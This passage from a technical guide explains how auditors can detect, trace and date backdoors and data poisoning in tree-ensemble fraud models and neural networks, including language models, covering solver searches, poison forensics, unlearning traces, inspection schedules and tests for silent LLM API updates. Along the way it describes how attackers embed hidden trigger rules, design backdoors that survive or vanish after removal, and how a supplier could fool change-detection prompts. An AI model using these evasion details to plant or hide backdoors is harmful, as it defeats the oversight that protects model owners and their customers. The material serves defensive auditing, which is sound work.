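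In the example, the highest possible contributions are 0.15 from the changed leaf for large claims, 0.56 from V1's leaf for Sundays and 0.11 from V0's reversed leaf for newer cars. They add up to 0.82. A large claim for a newer car can be filed on a Sunday, so the search ends there.

The search may take too long to finish on a full model, but it still produces a useful answer. Giving less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees makes the search reach complete choices sooner, though it may miss the best one. If the weight is 0.8 and the search finds a claim whose score rose by 2, no claim's score rose by more than 2/0.8, or 2.5. A low upper limit would be even more valuable because it could rule out a strong backdoor, whatever the trigger, which testing with sample claims can't do. A proof that no claim's score rose by more than 0.05, for example, would be enough to rule one out.

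The auditor can also ask a more specific question, such as whether any claim exists that V0 flags and V1 pays. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) describes a way to combine several ensembles in one query to a logic solver. It also warns that a solver can reach very large outputs by combining tree paths that are logically possible but break the rules of the field. The auditor has to write such rules into the query, or the solver may return impossible claims, such as one where the driver's licence is older than the driver.

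*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method always finds one quickly. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree adds 1 to the score if its clause is true and subtracts the total number of trees if it is false, so one false clause makes the score negative. An input with a positive score must therefore make every clause true, which solves the puzzle.

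Proving that two versions agree on every claim is also hard. According to *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), even checking that a single tree always gives the same answer as an ensemble is NP-hard. But the paper also reports exact solutions to a related problem on several practical datasets, so typical cases may be easier than the worst case.

Devos and colleagues report that Veritas found exact answers more often than the best earlier method and was orders of magnitude faster. Those results don't show how long comparing two versions would take. In many published tests, the program only has to determine whether a small change to one input can alter the model's output, so it can ignore most leaves. A search over all possible claims has to consider every leaf in both versions, so the insurer would have to time that search on its own model.

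### Hiding a rule and finding it

These results suggest that the attacker has the easier job. *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2022) studies hidden rules of the form "if these fields lie within these ranges, give this answer", which fits the insurer's trigger exactly. An attacker can embed such a rule in polynomial time, but extracting an unknown rule from the finished model is NP-hard. The paper's extraction method, which uses a logic solver, did recover embedded rules, but it may need far more time than embedding them did.

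That gap concerns an auditor who has only the finished model, and an auditor who also has V0 is often much better off. One of the two embedding methods edits a saved tree directly. To attach a rule about one field, it inserts two splits for the lower and upper ends of the trigger's range and one leaf with the attacker's answer. The rest of the tree does not change, so a side-by-side comparison immediately shows the three new nodes.

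The other method adds examples of the rule to the training data and retrains until every relevant path gives the attacker's answer. In a demonstration on a small dataset of iris flowers, the retrained tree had a similar layout to the original, with small changes throughout. Comparing the two trees would reveal these changes too, but it would be hard to tell which ones carry the rule.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a tool that implements the extraction and both ways of embedding a rule. It comes with several attacked models, which an auditor could use for practice.

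### A proof for single trees

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a very simple check can protect a single decision tree. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a clean tree, and then a trigger input is drawn at random. The attacker builds a backdoored tree that disagrees with the clean tree on the trigger, but on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean tree with a random input or the backdoored tree with the trigger, and has to tell which.

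The check uses only the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. Suppose that every input is a list of yes-or-no values and that all lists are equally likely. A leaf that depends on $d$ different values then contains $2^{-d}$ of all inputs. Let $d$ be the depth of the trigger's leaf in the clean tree and $d^*$ its depth in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves, so

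$$2^{-(d+d^*)} \le \varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, at least one of the leaves must be deep. A tree with few leaves sends most random inputs to shallow leaves, so the deep leaf is usually in the backdoored tree. For a tree with 20 leaves and a permitted error rate of 5%, the defender rejects any input whose leaf contains at most 0.05/20 = 0.25% of all inputs, which means a leaf at depth nine or more. The guarantee holds if the backdoor changes the answer for fewer than about six inputs in a million.

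The theorem does not cover boosted ensembles. Christiano and colleagues only suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that, like ensembles, give the same output throughout each region. One obstacle is that a claim reaches a leaf in every tree of an ensemble. The region those leaves share is likely to be tiny even for ordinary claims, so its size may no longer reveal the trigger. Another obstacle is that real claims are not spread evenly over all possible values.

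The proof also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, but someone attacking an insurer would choose it deliberately. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an attacker who knows the trigger before choosing the clean model can start with a backdoored model and remove the backdoor, leaving the defender able to do no better than guess. An auditor comparing V1 with V2 faces a similar problem. The auditor can see from the files where the two versions differ, but needs claims whose true status is known to tell which version is wrong.

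### When the owner retrains from scratch

A side-by-side comparison may reveal almost nothing if the insurer retrains the whole model every month. An ordinary change in the data can give an early tree a different first split. Every later tree then has different errors to correct, so tree 37 of V0 and tree 37 of V1 may have nothing in common. The comparison program would report nearly every subtree as replaced, whether or not the training data was poisoned.

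The versions' predictions will also differ more. On eight datasets, Lin and colleagues compared in-place deletion of 0.1% of the records with full retraining. The two resulting models disagreed on 0.4% to 3.8% of the test records, depending on the dataset, although neither was poisoned.

The search for the largest difference still works, because it doesn't require matching trees. But hardly any trees will cancel, and the largest difference may lie in a region of the input space with no training claims, where the model's outputs are more or less arbitrary. The auditor can run the same search on pairs of versions from months that nobody suspects. If the largest change in those months was usually around 3, a change of 3.1 in March is weak evidence of a backdoor.

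For short triggers, the auditor can avoid this problem by starting from real claims. The form has about 2.4 million combinations of three field values, as calculated earlier. The auditor can write each one into 200 claims known to be fraudulent and list the combinations that V1 pays far more often than V0. That makes 480 million test claims, which would take eight minutes per version at a million claims per second. Combinations of four would take about seven hours per version, with about 13 possible values for the fourth field. For longer triggers, the auditor would need a solver.

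## Looking for evidence after a backdoor has been removed

Suppose the motor insurer's fraud model is now at V2, which no longer has the backdoor. The auditor may still be able to show that V1 had one, depending on what the insurer kept. Ideally, the insurer kept V1 and every claim V1 decided.

### Replaying the claims that V1 decided

The auditor takes each claim from the month V1 was in service, runs it through V0, V1 and V2, and then sorts the claims by which versions would pay them.

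| V0 | V1 | V2 | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags | pays | pays | The March update taught the model something, and it stayed |
| pays | pays | flags | A later update taught the model something |
| pays | flags | pays | The claim is close to the threshold |
| flags | pays | flags | The claim is close to the threshold, or it contains the trigger |

Comparing only V0 with V1 would also pick up everything useful that the model learned in March. If the insurer removed only the poison, V2 still has that knowledge, so the three-way comparison filters it out. But if V2 is a restored copy of V0, the two give the same result on every claim, and the three-way comparison lists all of March's ordinary learning along with the backdoor.

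Results from Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of how many innocent claims to expect. They added 0.1% of new data to a two-outcome credit model and compared it with a model retrained from scratch. The two models disagreed on 0.59% of the test records, and on 1.17% for another two-outcome dataset. These rates describe the error of an update method, so the insurer should measure its own rate on months that nobody suspects. At 0.6%, V1 would disagree with V0 on 72 of 12,000 claims. If V1 pays half of these and V2 reverses every one, 36 innocent claims end up on the list.

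Suppose the attacker filed 15 fraudulent claims containing the trigger. V0 or V2 would probably have paid one of them, so the other 14 join the list and bring it to 50. The trigger's combination of values occurs in 0.02% of ordinary claims (2.4 in 12,000), so 50 random claims would contain it 0.01 times on average. The auditor doesn't know the combination and has to check 2.4 million of them. Even with that many to check, a combination this rare would appear by chance in four of the 50 claims in only about one in a thousand such lists. Four uses of the backdoor might therefore be enough to expose the trigger, though the real number will be somewhat higher because claims close to the threshold tend to resemble each other.

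The scores help too. An innocent claim might go from a 49% probability of being legitimate in V0 to 52% in V1 and back to 49%, while a triggered one goes from 8% to 95% and back to 9%. If $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the three versions' scores, the auditor can rank claims by

$$d(x) = \min\{\,s_1(x)-s_0(x),\; s_1(x)-s_2(x)\,\},$$

which is large only when V1 is much more lenient than both of the others.

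If the insurer deleted V1, V1's archived decisions can be used instead, but this ranking also requires archived scores. Decisions that staff overruled by hand will look like disagreements unless the archive marks them.

Replay fails if the attacker never used the trigger, since no stored claim contains it. It also fails if the insurer didn't store the claims, or stored them in a different form from the one the model received. For example, an insurer might correct a wrong deductible after an inspection and overwrite the original value. If the attacker had invented that deductible to complete the trigger, the correction removes the trigger from the stored claim, so V1 will flag the claim when the auditor replays it.

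### From one suspicious decision to the training records

Sometimes the auditor starts with a single suspicious decision, such as a payment for an accident that turned out to be staged. This makes the training data much easier to search, because the auditor has to count only that claim's 1,140 combinations of three values in the March data instead of all 2.4 million. It also takes fewer matching claims to make chance an unlikely explanation. If each combination appears in an average of 2.4 claims a month, one of the 1,140 has to appear in 11 claims, compared with about 16 in a search of all 2.4 million.

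Neural networks that process images or text need a different method. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first tool that traces a wrong answer to the poisoned training records that caused it. The tool needs the input, the wrong answer, the model and all the training data. It groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters and uses a fast unlearning method to find groups that did not contribute to the wrong answer. It discards those groups, regroups the remaining records, and repeats the process until only the responsible records are left.

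The tool works on groups of records because a single poisoned record often has little effect by itself. Shan and colleagues say this is why influence functions, which score records one at a time, performed poorly. On CIFAR-10, influence functions had precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Their own tool reached over 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. Three of these attacks used correctly labelled poison.

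At those rates, the tool would find 39 of the 40 invented claims and wrongly flag fewer than one of the other March claims. However, precision tends to fall when poison is rarer, and 40 claims in 12,000 is a very small share. The team aimed for high precision because a false positive can lead to a false accusation.

For a temporary backdoor, the auditor has to run the tool on V1, since V2 no longer gives the wrong answer. The tool also needs the deleted records. If the insurer has erased the forty claims, only innocent ones are left to search, and the result could incriminate an honest broker. Tracing might do better against an attacker who deletes only part of the poison, as Song and colleagues probably did, because the rest can still be found. Tracing cannot help against an insider who edited the weights, an attack that Shan and colleagues exclude from their study. A wrong answer may also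 be an ordinary model error unrelated to poisoning.

Later papers extend poison forensics. *UTrace* (2024) applies it to private collaborative learning, and *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, 2026) traces poisoned images by clustering their features.

### Tracing in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a central server, which averages them. Several insurers could build a shared fraud model this way without showing each other their claims. The server never receives the training records, so an auditor can at best trace a backdoor to a participant and a round of training.

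*Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) looks for past attacks by replaying one input through every stored version of the model. The method starts with an input that has triggered the backdoor in the released model and records the model's output. It then gives the same input to the shared model from each earlier round and measures how similar the output is to the recorded one. If the similarity over six rounds is 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.90, the output changed sharply between the third and fourth rounds and again between the fifth and sixth. Three anomaly detectors check for such jumps, and the tool marks a round as an attack if at least two of them flag it.

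The team tested this on two sets of small greyscale images, with 100 participants, ten per round. The attackers alternated between honest and poisoned updates. Depending on the setting, 64% to 88% of the rounds the tool flagged were real attack rounds, but it found only 35% to 70% of all attack rounds. It missed more of them when the attackers poisoned more rounds, because once the model has the backdoor, further poison hardly changes its output. An auditor can therefore expect to find the first insertion more easily than later ones.

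To identify the attackers, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues count how often each participant appears in the marked rounds. They estimate that an attacker takes part in an attack round with a probability of at least 50%, compared with at most 10% for an honest participant. Two appearances are then 25 times as likely for an attacker. But if only three of the 100 participants are attackers, the odds that a participant with two appearances is one of them are

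$$25 \times \frac{3}{97} \approx 0.77,$$

which is a probability of about 44%. A third appearance raises it to 79%. In the experiments, 46% to 79% of the participants that the tool accused were guilty, which is too few to act on without other evidence.

The method assumes that the released model still has the backdoor. If a later update removed it, the auditor could compare each version with the output that V1 gave at the time. The removal should then appear as a sudden fall in similarity, and the auditor could date both the insertion and the removal, but the team did not test this.

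In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) also start from one misclassified input. They call their tool, FLForensics, the first poison-forensics method for federated learning, although Zeng, Zhou and colleagues had much the same aim three years earlier. Jia and colleagues prove that it can separate honest from malicious participants under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five datasets, including against attackers who tried to evade it.

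### Attack success left over in trees

If the insurer kept only V2, the auditor has to look for traces of the backdoor in V2. In Lin and colleagues' tree models, attack success stayed slightly above its starting level on all four datasets.

Whether these gaps are larger than chance depends on how many records the team tested. Their description leaves it unclear whether they put the trigger into the whole test set or only part of it. But the percentages for the three smaller datasets all correspond to whole numbers of records out of the full test sets (for Optdigits, 160 and 174 out of 1,796), so they probably used all of it. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then

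$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the average of the two rates and $n$ the number of test records. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. The last column of the table gives the share of ordinary test records on which a model disagreed with a retrained one after an ordinary deletion of 0.1% of the data.

| Dataset | Test records | In attacker's class before backdoor | After removal | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Ordinary disagreement |
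|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 1,796 | 160 | 174 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.1% |
| Pendigits | 3,497 | 139 | 194 | 1.58 | 0.51 | 0.5% |
| Letter | 5,000 | 69 | 174 | 2.10 | 0.31 | 3.1% |
| Covtype | 290,506 | about 138,900 | about 150,200 | 3.88 | 0.13 | 3.7% |

The gap on Optdigits could easily be chance. The other three gaps are 3, 7 and 30 standard errors wide. Because both versions classified the same records, a test that compared their predictions record by record would be more sensitive and might detect a difference on Optdigits too, but it would require the individual predictions.

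A gap that exceeds sampling noise could still come from the update method's ordinary errors. On Pendigits, the gap is three times the ordinary disagreement rate, so such errors are a poor explanation. On Letter, the disagreement rate is higher than the gap, but with 26 classes, only a fraction of ordinary disagreements should land in the attacker's class. These comparisons are rough because Lin and colleagues measured disagreement on records without the trigger. A triggered record, whose first few values are all zero, may be unlike anything in the training data, and even two clean models may classify it differently. The right control would be to delete the same number of ordinary records from a clean model and measure how often triggered records land in the attacker's class.

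The motor insurer's figures show how little a small test can detect. V0 paid 12 of 200 triggered frauds and V2 paid 14, a gap of one point with a standard error of 2.5. For a true gap $g$ to equal two standard errors, the auditor needs

$$n \approx \frac{8\,p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

triggered claims, or about 4,900 here. They can write the trigger into old fraudulent claims, if the insurer has that many.

All of this requires knowing the trigger and having V0. An auditor who knows the trigger has usually found better evidence already. Without V0, an auditor can't tell whether a 7% payment rate in V2 for frauds with a certain combination of values is left over from the backdoor or was always 7%. The auditor would have to train a clean substitute for V0 and accept that it differs from V2 in other ways.

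### What neural unlearning leaves behind

Neural networks often keep far more of a removed backdoor. Song and colleagues compared their own attack with four older ones on CIFAR-10, and removed each backdoor with two approximate unlearning methods, First-Order and UnrollSGD. They tuned one version of their own trigger for each method. Each pair of figures in the table gives the First-Order result, then the UnrollSGD result.

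| Attack | Attack success before | After unlearning | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 29.8% | 6.7% / 1.1% | 2.3 / 5.1 |
| WaNet | 65.3% | 29.5% / 6.4% | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| Sleeper Agent | 90.3% | 57.5% / 18.6% | 2.1 / 10.4 |
| COMBAT | 98.5% | 46.0% / 17.6% | 4.0 / 12.1 |
| Song and colleagues, tuned for First-Order | 98.4% | 25.1% / 4.4% | 4.3 / 11.4 |
| Song and colleagues, tuned for UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 12.9% / 0.1% | 3.2 / 10.9 |

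If an attacker hasn't designed the trigger for removal, the backdoor can still work half the time after an update meant to remove it. Testing a few dozen triggered inputs would reveal this, and a scanner might find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Even triggers designed for removal usually left something behind. In federated learning, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues removed backdoors by subtracting the suspected attackers' updates. Attack success fell from about 98% to between 6% and 19%, compared with less than 0.5% in a clean model.

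The 0.1% in the last row may be too low. That model misclassified 16.7% of ordinary images. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.9% of images would be wrongly assigned to the attacker's class. The unlearning seems to have pushed triggered images away from that class, so an auditor should be suspicious of unusually low rates as well as high ones.

The owner can measure the loss of clean accuracy without knowing the trigger. With 1,000 ordinary test claims, the standard error of a change in accuracy is about 1.2 points, so the owner would notice a four-point drop but miss a loss as small as WaNet's. Further training on clean data might also restore the accuracy before anyone checks.

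A drop in accuracy mainly shows that the unlearning method damaged the model, which it might also have done while deleting an honest customer's records. If V1 is still available, the auditor can check this by using the same method to delete the same number of ordinary records from a copy of it. If accuracy falls by two points in this test but fell by ten after the suspicious deletion, the records removed in that deletion deserve a closer look. If it fell by ten both times, the drop is no evidence of a backdoor.

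### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

An auditor may suspect that somebody used unlearning without logging it. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning often leaves traces that a simple classifier can detect in a language model's answers. They used two methods, RMU and NPO, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from each of four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. RMU scrambles the model's internal response to text on the hazardous subject, while NPO trains the model away from its earlier answers.

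For each pair of models, they collected answers from the original and the unlearned version and trained a small network to tell which version wrote an answer. Half of the training questions were about the forgotten subject and half were general. The table shows how often the network was right on new questions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For NPO, the table gives the lowest of the three results.

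| Model | RMU: forgotten subject | RMU: general questions | RMU: ordinary chat | NPO: lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

NPO was easy to detect because it made the answers worse on every subject. RMU's traces were fainter, but a classifier detected them almost perfectly from the model's last internal values, just before the model scores the next word. On Llama, the classifier was right at least 99.4% of the time for all three kinds of question. The shift RMU caused was also directly visible in the middle layers it modifies, even when the questions were unrelated to the forgotten subject.

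These figures are for single answers, so an auditor could do better by combining many. If a classifier is right 79% of the time for both versions and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 25 answers is right more than 99% of the time.

The classifier needs examples from before and after the unlearning, but an auditor with only V2 has none from before. Classifiers trained on one model sometimes worked on another. The one trained on Zephyr's internal values was right 99% of the time on Qwen and Yi and 75% on Llama. The one trained on Llama did little better than guessing on the other three, at 49% to 58%. If V0 is still available, the auditor could unlearn something from a copy of it, train a classifier on the original and the copy, and apply it to V2. This might work better than applying a classifier to an unrelated model, since V2 descends from V0, but Chen and colleagues did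 not try it.

This kind of classifier also can't distinguish a removed backdoor from an ordinary deletion. It labels a model as either original or unlearned and has no category for one that has had another month of fine-tuning, so any extra training may trigger a positive result. Because the insurer processes honest deletion requests every month, a positive result matters only if the log records no deletions.

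In a second experiment, which is closer to what the auditor wants, Chen and colleagues took models they knew had unlearned something and tried to tell which questions were about the forgotten subject. They used four measurements of the next-word probabilities, including entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. On the forgotten subject, RMU raised Llama's entropy from 4.4 to 7.3, while on general questions it raised it only from 5.6 to 5.8. NPO instead lowered entropy, making the model almost certain of its next word. The test identified the right questions more than 70% of the time.

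The auditor could try this on the insurer's summariser by testing V2 on claims containing many different phrases and looking for any that make its predictions unusually scattered or certain. "Amber invoice" might be one of them. But the method may work less well on a backdoor, because a trigger can be only two words long and the forgotten subject in these experiments covered 3,668 questions. One of the four measurements also requires the original model.

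### Teaching the backdoor again

Chen and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Hu and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger, in which a little fine-tuning recovered information that unlearning had supposedly removed. Those studies concern knowledge rather than backdoors. If removed backdoors are also easy to restore, the auditor can test for one by training copies of V0 and V2 on the suspected backdoor and checking which learns it faster.

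The earlier example with two weights shows why V2 might be faster. The backdoor's effect was $a \times b$, and the removal set $b$ to zero but left $a$, which detects the trigger, at 2. Suppose the auditor trains both copies to restore the full effect of 6 by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-6)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta a = 0.01\,(6-ab)\,b, \qquad \Delta b = 0.01\,(6-ab)\,a .$$

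In V2, $b$ grows quickly from the first step because $a$ is already large, and half the effect has returned after 14 steps. V0 has to learn both weights, which start at 0.1 here because real weights are rarely exactly zero, and it takes about 55 steps to reach the same level.

A real V2 might learn faster for other reasons, such as having had more training. The auditor can check this by repeating the test with 20 made-up phrases about as long and rare as the suspected trigger. If V2's advantage over V0 is larger for "amber invoice" than for all 20 others, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 21, or about 5%.

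Fast relearning would be more specific than the other signs, because it concerns one phrase and one harmful behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why an ordinary deletion would make "amber invoice" easier to connect with "genuine". It still wouldn't be proof, because V2 might have learned to notice the phrase from honest invoices, much like the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. The auditor also has to know the trigger or have a short list of candidates.

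For a tree ensemble, the equivalent test is to add poisoned claims one at a time to the training data of V0 and V2, and count how many each model needs before it approves fraudulent claims that contain the trigger. V2 should need fewer if the update method left the trigger's splits in place after the deletion. Both tests fail if an insider restored V0, because V0 and V2 are then identical and will learn the backdoor at the same speed.

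## Choosing when to inspect, with a worked audit

Suppose the insurer updates its fraud model every day and an auditor inspects the version in service once a month. If a backdoor lasts three days and the attacker doesn't know the inspection date, the auditor has a 3 in 30, or 10%, chance of inspecting a backdoored version. If the auditor always inspects on the first of the month, the attacker can insert the backdoor on the second, and the auditor has no chance of inspecting a backdoored version.

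Adding inspections raises the chance of catching the backdoor only gradually. Four inspections on random days would give a 36% chance. Four evenly spaced inspections with a random starting day would give about 40%, but an attacker who notices the first can work out when the rest will happen.

| Schedule | Chance if the attacker doesn't know the schedule | Chance if the attacker knows it | Inspections a month |
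|---|---|---|---|
| Same date every month | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| New random date every month | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Every version before release | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Every version stored and inspected later | 100% | 100%, unless the attacker can delete versions | 30 |

These are the chances of inspecting a backdoored version, and the inspection can still miss the backdoor. Only inspection before release can stop the attacker from using the backdoor. But at that point the auditor has no archived decisions or deletion requests. It therefore makes sense to run quick checks before release and store every version.

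### What inspection games add

Game theorists have studied inspectors with limited resources for decades. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has $m$ inspections to spread over $n$ periods, and a violator who can see when each inspection happens. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period, much like an auditor who can examine only the version in service. The best strategy is to inspect in the current period with probability

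$$\frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,m)}, \qquad s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i},$$

where $b$ is the penalty for being caught divided by the gain from a successful violation.

With one inspection left, this probability is $1/(n+b)$. If the penalty equals the gain and four weeks remain, the auditor should inspect in the first week with probability 1/5. As long as the inspection remains unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second week, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last. An attacker who strikes in the first week succeeds with probability 4/5, while one who waits for the inspection and strikes afterwards succeeds with probability 3/5 but is never caught.

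The auditor can take away the second option by making a fresh random draw for every version, so the attacker can't use past inspections to predict the next one. Attacking is then not worthwhile if the probability of inspection exceeds $1/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the attacker's loss from getting caught divided by the gain from a success. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10% of versions, or about 11% if inspections catch only nine backdoors in ten. If the loss only equals the gain, the threshold rises to half of all versions.

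von Stengel also shows that the inspector does better by committing to a random schedule, because the violator then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The insurer should therefore announce that it inspects at random but keep the dates secret. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes an older model in which a violator can pay to avoid exposure, which is a good reason to send inspection results to more than one person.

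Storing every version changes the game, because the auditor no longer has to inspect in the period when the violation happens.

### How much auditing keeps a backdoor from lasting

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, July 2026) calculates how much auditing it takes to keep a backdoor out of the finished model. In its setup, an owner gives each training step to one of many outside trainers, picking a malicious trainer with probability $p$ and an honest one with probability $q = 1-p$. Inserting the backdoor takes $\tau$ malicious steps. The backdoor then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row before it becomes too weak to use.

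They model this as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the state records how far the insertion or the fading has got. At one extreme, honest steps leave a half-finished insertion intact, and inserting the backdoor takes $\tau/p$ steps on average. At the other, a single honest step wipes it out, and the average is $(1-p^\tau)/(q\,p^\tau)$. Once the backdoor works, every malicious step restores it to full strength, so it lasts for an average of

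$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

steps. In the long run it is active for a share $\mu_A/(\mu_A+r)$ of the time, where $r$ is $1/p$ at the first extreme and $1/p^{\tau}$ at the second.

The two extremes can differ greatly. If 90% of trainers are honest, $\tau = 5$ and $\pi = 10$, the backdoor is active 68.6% of the time at one extreme and 0.02% at the other.

Next, the owner audits a random share $v$ of the steps and catches a share $d$ of the malicious ones it audits. Auditing 10% of steps with a 90% detection rate blocks only 9% of malicious steps, so the defence relies mainly on penalties. Each time the owner catches a trainer, it reduces that trainer's chance of selection by a fixed fraction. Malicious trainers gradually lose their share of the steps, and the attacker's chance of success tends to zero.

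The team tested this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, over 10,000 steps. Without audits, the final attack success rate was 99.52%. Auditing 10% of steps reduced it to 7.20%, left clean accuracy at about 80% and added 2.76% to the running time.

But the auditor in this experiment was simulated, with an assumed detection rate of 90%. The team bases that rate on its earlier paper, Proof-of-Training-Steps, which reported no detection rates. The simulation also has no false alarms, so honest trainers never lose their place.

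The result also looks better than the formulas predict. The owner would catch malicious trainers at most about 450 times in 10,000 steps, or about nine times per trainer. With the paper's 20% penalty, each would keep at least 13% of its original weight, and together they would still get about 12% of the steps. The team estimated $\tau$ at 2 and $\pi$ at 27 for this attack, and at those values a backdoor refreshed that often would rarely fade. The experiment may have used harsher penalties than the formula, or the backdoor may have faded faster than estimated.

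The paper's definition of success matters even more for a temporary backdoor. The attacker wins only if the backdoor works when training ends, and the attacker doesn't know when that will be. The insurer's model is in use throughout training, so a backdoor can do damage as soon as it works. With the team's estimates, it would work after four to seven steps on average, while the owner would first catch a malicious trainer after about 22. The insurer could still borrow the idea of penalties by checking more of a broker's claims after a random check finds a false one.

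### When the auditor sees only the answers

An outside auditor may only be able to query the model, without access to logs, data or model files. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model being queried may no longer be the one described in the supplier's compliance documents. Several recent tests can detect an unannounced update to a language model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same 25 prompts to both versions of a model, about ten times each. If answers from different versions match at fewer positions than answers from the same version, the model has probably changed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression and watermarking. It also detected fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the prompts. For example, training a model on computer code changed how it continued Wikipedia articles.

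*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) lets the auditor check the result after every prompt. The test works like a series of bets, starting with one coin, that some behaviour, such as toxicity, differs between the versions. If it doesn't, the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%, so the auditor can raise the alarm whenever the total reaches 20. This limits false alarms within one comparison, but each new update brings another risk of up to 5%.

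Two later tests need only single tokens. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x" and compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test averages them over ten requests. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output tokens, not their probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are equally likely and more likely than any other, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

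| Test | Answers needed from the current model | Smallest fine-tuning change detected |
|---|---|---|
| Matching whole answers | 250, of up to 50 tokens | 42 steps, detected more than half the time |
| Betting on a behaviour | Hundreds, up to 2,000 | The mildest removal of safety training, detected almost 80% of the time |
| Token probabilities | 10 single tokens | One step |
| Tied tokens | 15 single tokens | One step, with a changed model scoring higher than an unchanged one 87% of the time |

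The probability test was less sensitive to LoRA, which changes the weights far less. Only 23% of the interfaces the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. Over more than four months, the test flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 interfaces. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

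The tied-token test flagged changes in eight of 53 interfaces over 23 days, and a public changelog confirmed one of them. An auditor who keeps old reference answers could also notice that a model changed and later changed back. That would be a reason to ask the supplier for its log.

These tests show that something changed but don't identify the cause, which could be new hardware, a monthly refresh or a backdoor. A dishonest supplier could also recognise one-letter prompts and answer them with the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison's conclusion that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

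To find the backdoor itself, the auditor has to send an input that contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that at least one of $n$ random inputs contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

The motor insurer's combination occurs in 0.02% of claims, so 250 random claims have a 5% chance of containing it and 10,000 have an 86% chance. But V1's answers look wrong only when the claim is also fraudulent. If one claim in ten is fraudulent, the chance that 10,000 claims produce an answer that looks wrong is 18%. For a phrase that occurs in one document in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion documents to have a 95% chance of finding it.

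### False alarms over a year of updates

An auditor who checks every update must also handle false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of clean updates, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weekly updates is $1-0.99^{52}$, or 41%. The weight detector of Zeng, Severi and colleagues wrongly flagged 9.68% of clean files. At that rate, weekly checks would produce about five false alarms a year.

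That detector caught 91.43% of edited files. If one version in 1,000 is bad, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9143}{0.001 \times 0.9143 + 0.999 \times 0.0968} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or about one in 107. The auditor can add a second check and act only when both raise an alarm. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first:

| Second check | False alarms a year | Bad versions caught | Correct alarms |
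|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 91% | 1 in 107 |
| Makes its errors independently | 0.5 | 84% | 1 in 12 |
| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 2.5 | 84% | 1 in 59 |
| Always agrees with the first | 5.0 | 91% | 1 in 107 |

Two checks that measure the size of the weight changes will probably fail together, for example when the owner raises the learning rate. A check on weights and a check on training data have less in common, though an unusual month can still set off both. An attacker who knows both checks may also be able to evade both.

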